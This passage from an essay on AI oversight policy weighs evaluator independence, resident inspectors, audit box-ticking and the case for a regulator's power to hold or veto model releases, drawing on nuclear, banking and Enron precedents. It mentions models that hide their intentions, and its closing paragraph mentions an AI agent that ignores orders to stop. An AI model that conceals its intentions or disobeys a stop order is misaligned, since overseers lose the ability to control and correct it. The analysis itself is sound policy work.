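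Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the main problem was probably their incentives. But the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. It is also much easier to repeat a smokestack reading than a judgement about whether an AI model hides its intentions.

AI regulators could still copy most of the design. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them at random, and pay them from a levy on developers. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the work. If an auditor had softened five findings out of 100, rechecking 20 at random would catch at least one about 68% of the time. Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The pre-signing text already makes large developers share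 the state's cost of running the law, so Illinois could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

By early October 2026, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

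The partnership is a bigger worry than the fee. In an invented example, the evaluation earns Accenture $20 million a year and the partnership earns it $500 million. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the partnership by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $25 million, more than the fee. Without anyone at Accenture being dishonest, a manager might suggest gentler wording or decide that a doubtful finding needs another month of checking.

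Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. A group of evaluators has also argued, in an open letter described by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would fail that test at Anthropic, but it may still do useful work there because it is large enough to survive losing one client and can supply more people than a small nonprofit. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it treated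 Accenture's findings as help with its own controls and relied on evaluators without such ties for conclusions it wants the public to believe.

METR has no such ties, and evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators, and is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. But nonprofits depend on donors, who have views of their own. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Whether or not that distrust is fair, an evaluator funded through a levy would be less exposed to it than one funded by donors, and less dependent on the developer than one the developer pays directly.

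### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

An evaluator can grow too close to the organization it reviews, even with no money at stake. Government inspectors work full-time inside nuclear plants and large banks, so both industries have decades of experience with this problem.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually stations at least two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant and replaces them after a few years. Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, and staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators similar "employee-like access", but an NRC inspector has it by law and works for an agency that can shut the reactor down.

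Even so, resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed years of corrosion in the lid of the reactor. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC staff had drafted an order the previous autumn to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so in large part to limit the owner's costs.

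Bank examiners have failed in a similar way. Federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission. The regulator's own 2017 review found that examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints in January 2010 and did not follow them up properly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review criticised supervisors for not forcing the bank to fix its problems sooner.

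The bank examiners already had the important information, and the NRC suspected enough to draft an order. Better access would have helped less than a rule about what happens after a serious finding, such as referring it to a more senior official if the company hasn't fixed it within 60 days. METR's researchers at Anthropic could also have findings that don't lead to action, and they have none of the regulators' legal authority.

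Failures like these get more attention than the accidents that inspectors prevent, so randomly assigned inspections are a fairer test. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that, compared with similar firms the agency had not picked, injuries at the inspected firms fell by about 9% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign of lost jobs. Those inspectors could impose fines and were looking for familiar hazards, so an evaluator at an AI lab might achieve less. But the study is good evidence that outside inspection can prevent harm without much economic damage.

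### Scarce evaluators, empty checklists and delay

There may not be enough qualified people for all this work. Under the accord, six companies are looking for auditors in the same month. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that the strictest rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

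The shortage also seems manageable, judging by those numbers. Ten developers with six resident evaluators each would need 60 people, a tiny part of the industry's workforce. But the same people could earn far more building models. A levy to fund competitive salaries would help, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to train. In the meantime, governments could reserve the most thorough reviews for the few models most likely to do severe harm.

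Critics also expect compulsory audits to become box-ticking. A company can write a framework that is easy to follow, follow it, and pass every year. Auditors may prefer this too, since confirming that a meeting took place is much quicker than finding out whether anyone there asked a hard question. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring outside auditors to trace some real safety concerns through to a decision, as an internal auditor could. Even a checklist audit would catch a company that had skipped its promised tests altogether.

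A passed audit may also reassure people more than it should. Customers who read that a company has "an external auditor to monitor model safety" will probably not ask whether the auditor tested any models. Illinois's bill partly deals with this by making auditors describe their methods and the information they reviewed. It would be better still if the first paragraph of the public summary listed what they didn't examine, since few customers will read to the end.

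How much outside review delays a launch depends on the type of review. A yearly audit needn't delay any particular launch, but for the same reason it is unlikely to stop a bad one. The EU's tests come before a model reaches the market, so a company that doesn't start them during internal use could fall a month behind a competitor, and would likely object to the law.

### Whether an outside body should be able to block a release

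None of the evaluators now working at frontier developers can stop a launch. In some other industries, outsiders have that power. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and nobody can run a nuclear reactor there without a licence.

The best argument for a similar power over AI is that the people who decide on a launch don't bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. They also tend to discount advice, and a veto works even if they don't listen. A veto would also improve evaluators' access. When evaluators can only advise, a company that shows them very little may get a report that found nothing, and can still launch. If the company needed their approval, it would have a reason to give them the logs they need promptly.

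The first argument against letting an outside body block deployments is that it would tend to be too cautious. People would blame it for any disaster it allowed, but hardly anyone would notice a useful product that it held up for six months. Companies would also have more reason to lobby it, hire its staff or control what it sees. Engineers might talk less freely to an evaluator who could cancel their work, and METR's access at Anthropic depends heavily on such conversations. There is also no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be, so a veto would give a lot of discretion to a few unelected people. A developer in a country without such a rule could release a similar model anyway.

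Whether an outside body should be able to veto releases depends partly on how much a disaster would cost, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the body reviews 100 releases, of which two have a serious flaw. It catches one of the two and wrongly objects to 5% of the 98 sound releases, or about five. If each wrongful delay costs $20 million, the total is $98 million. Companies would often act on a correct warning even without a veto. If they would do so 80% of the time, the veto prevents 0.2 disasters per 100 releases, so it is worth having only if a disaster would cost more than $490 million ($98 million divided by 0.2).

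These numbers are invented, and the calculation slightly understates the case for a veto because it assumes that companies would ignore every false alarm if they could. But it suggests that a veto makes sense for extreme risks and not for ordinary faults. The break-even point is about half the $1 billion in property damage that California and Illinois use to define a catastrophe. It would fall to about $120 million if companies acted on only 20% of correct warnings. A developer that wants to avoid being subject to a veto therefore has a good reason to keep a public record of the advice it accepted.

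The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is a warning for both sides of this argument, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close it and gave way because of the cost. Stopping the launch of a frontier model could cost its developer far more. Officials would feel that pressure too, so they might not dare to use a legal power to block it.

A temporary hold would be easier to use than a permanent veto. Evaluators who found a serious fault could delay a release for perhaps 20 business days while a regulator decided whether to extend the hold. A false alarm would then delay the release by a month at most, and a public official would make the final decision. In the EU, a panel of scientific experts can already send the AI Office a formal alert that prompts an investigation, but the panel can't hold up a release in the meantime.

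A month would be long enough to run 50 overnight sessions of Ines's agent and see how often it ignored an order to stop. But the laws in Illinois and California define deployment as giving a model to a third party. A hold that used the same definition would keep the agent from customers but let the company's own engineers go on running it every night.
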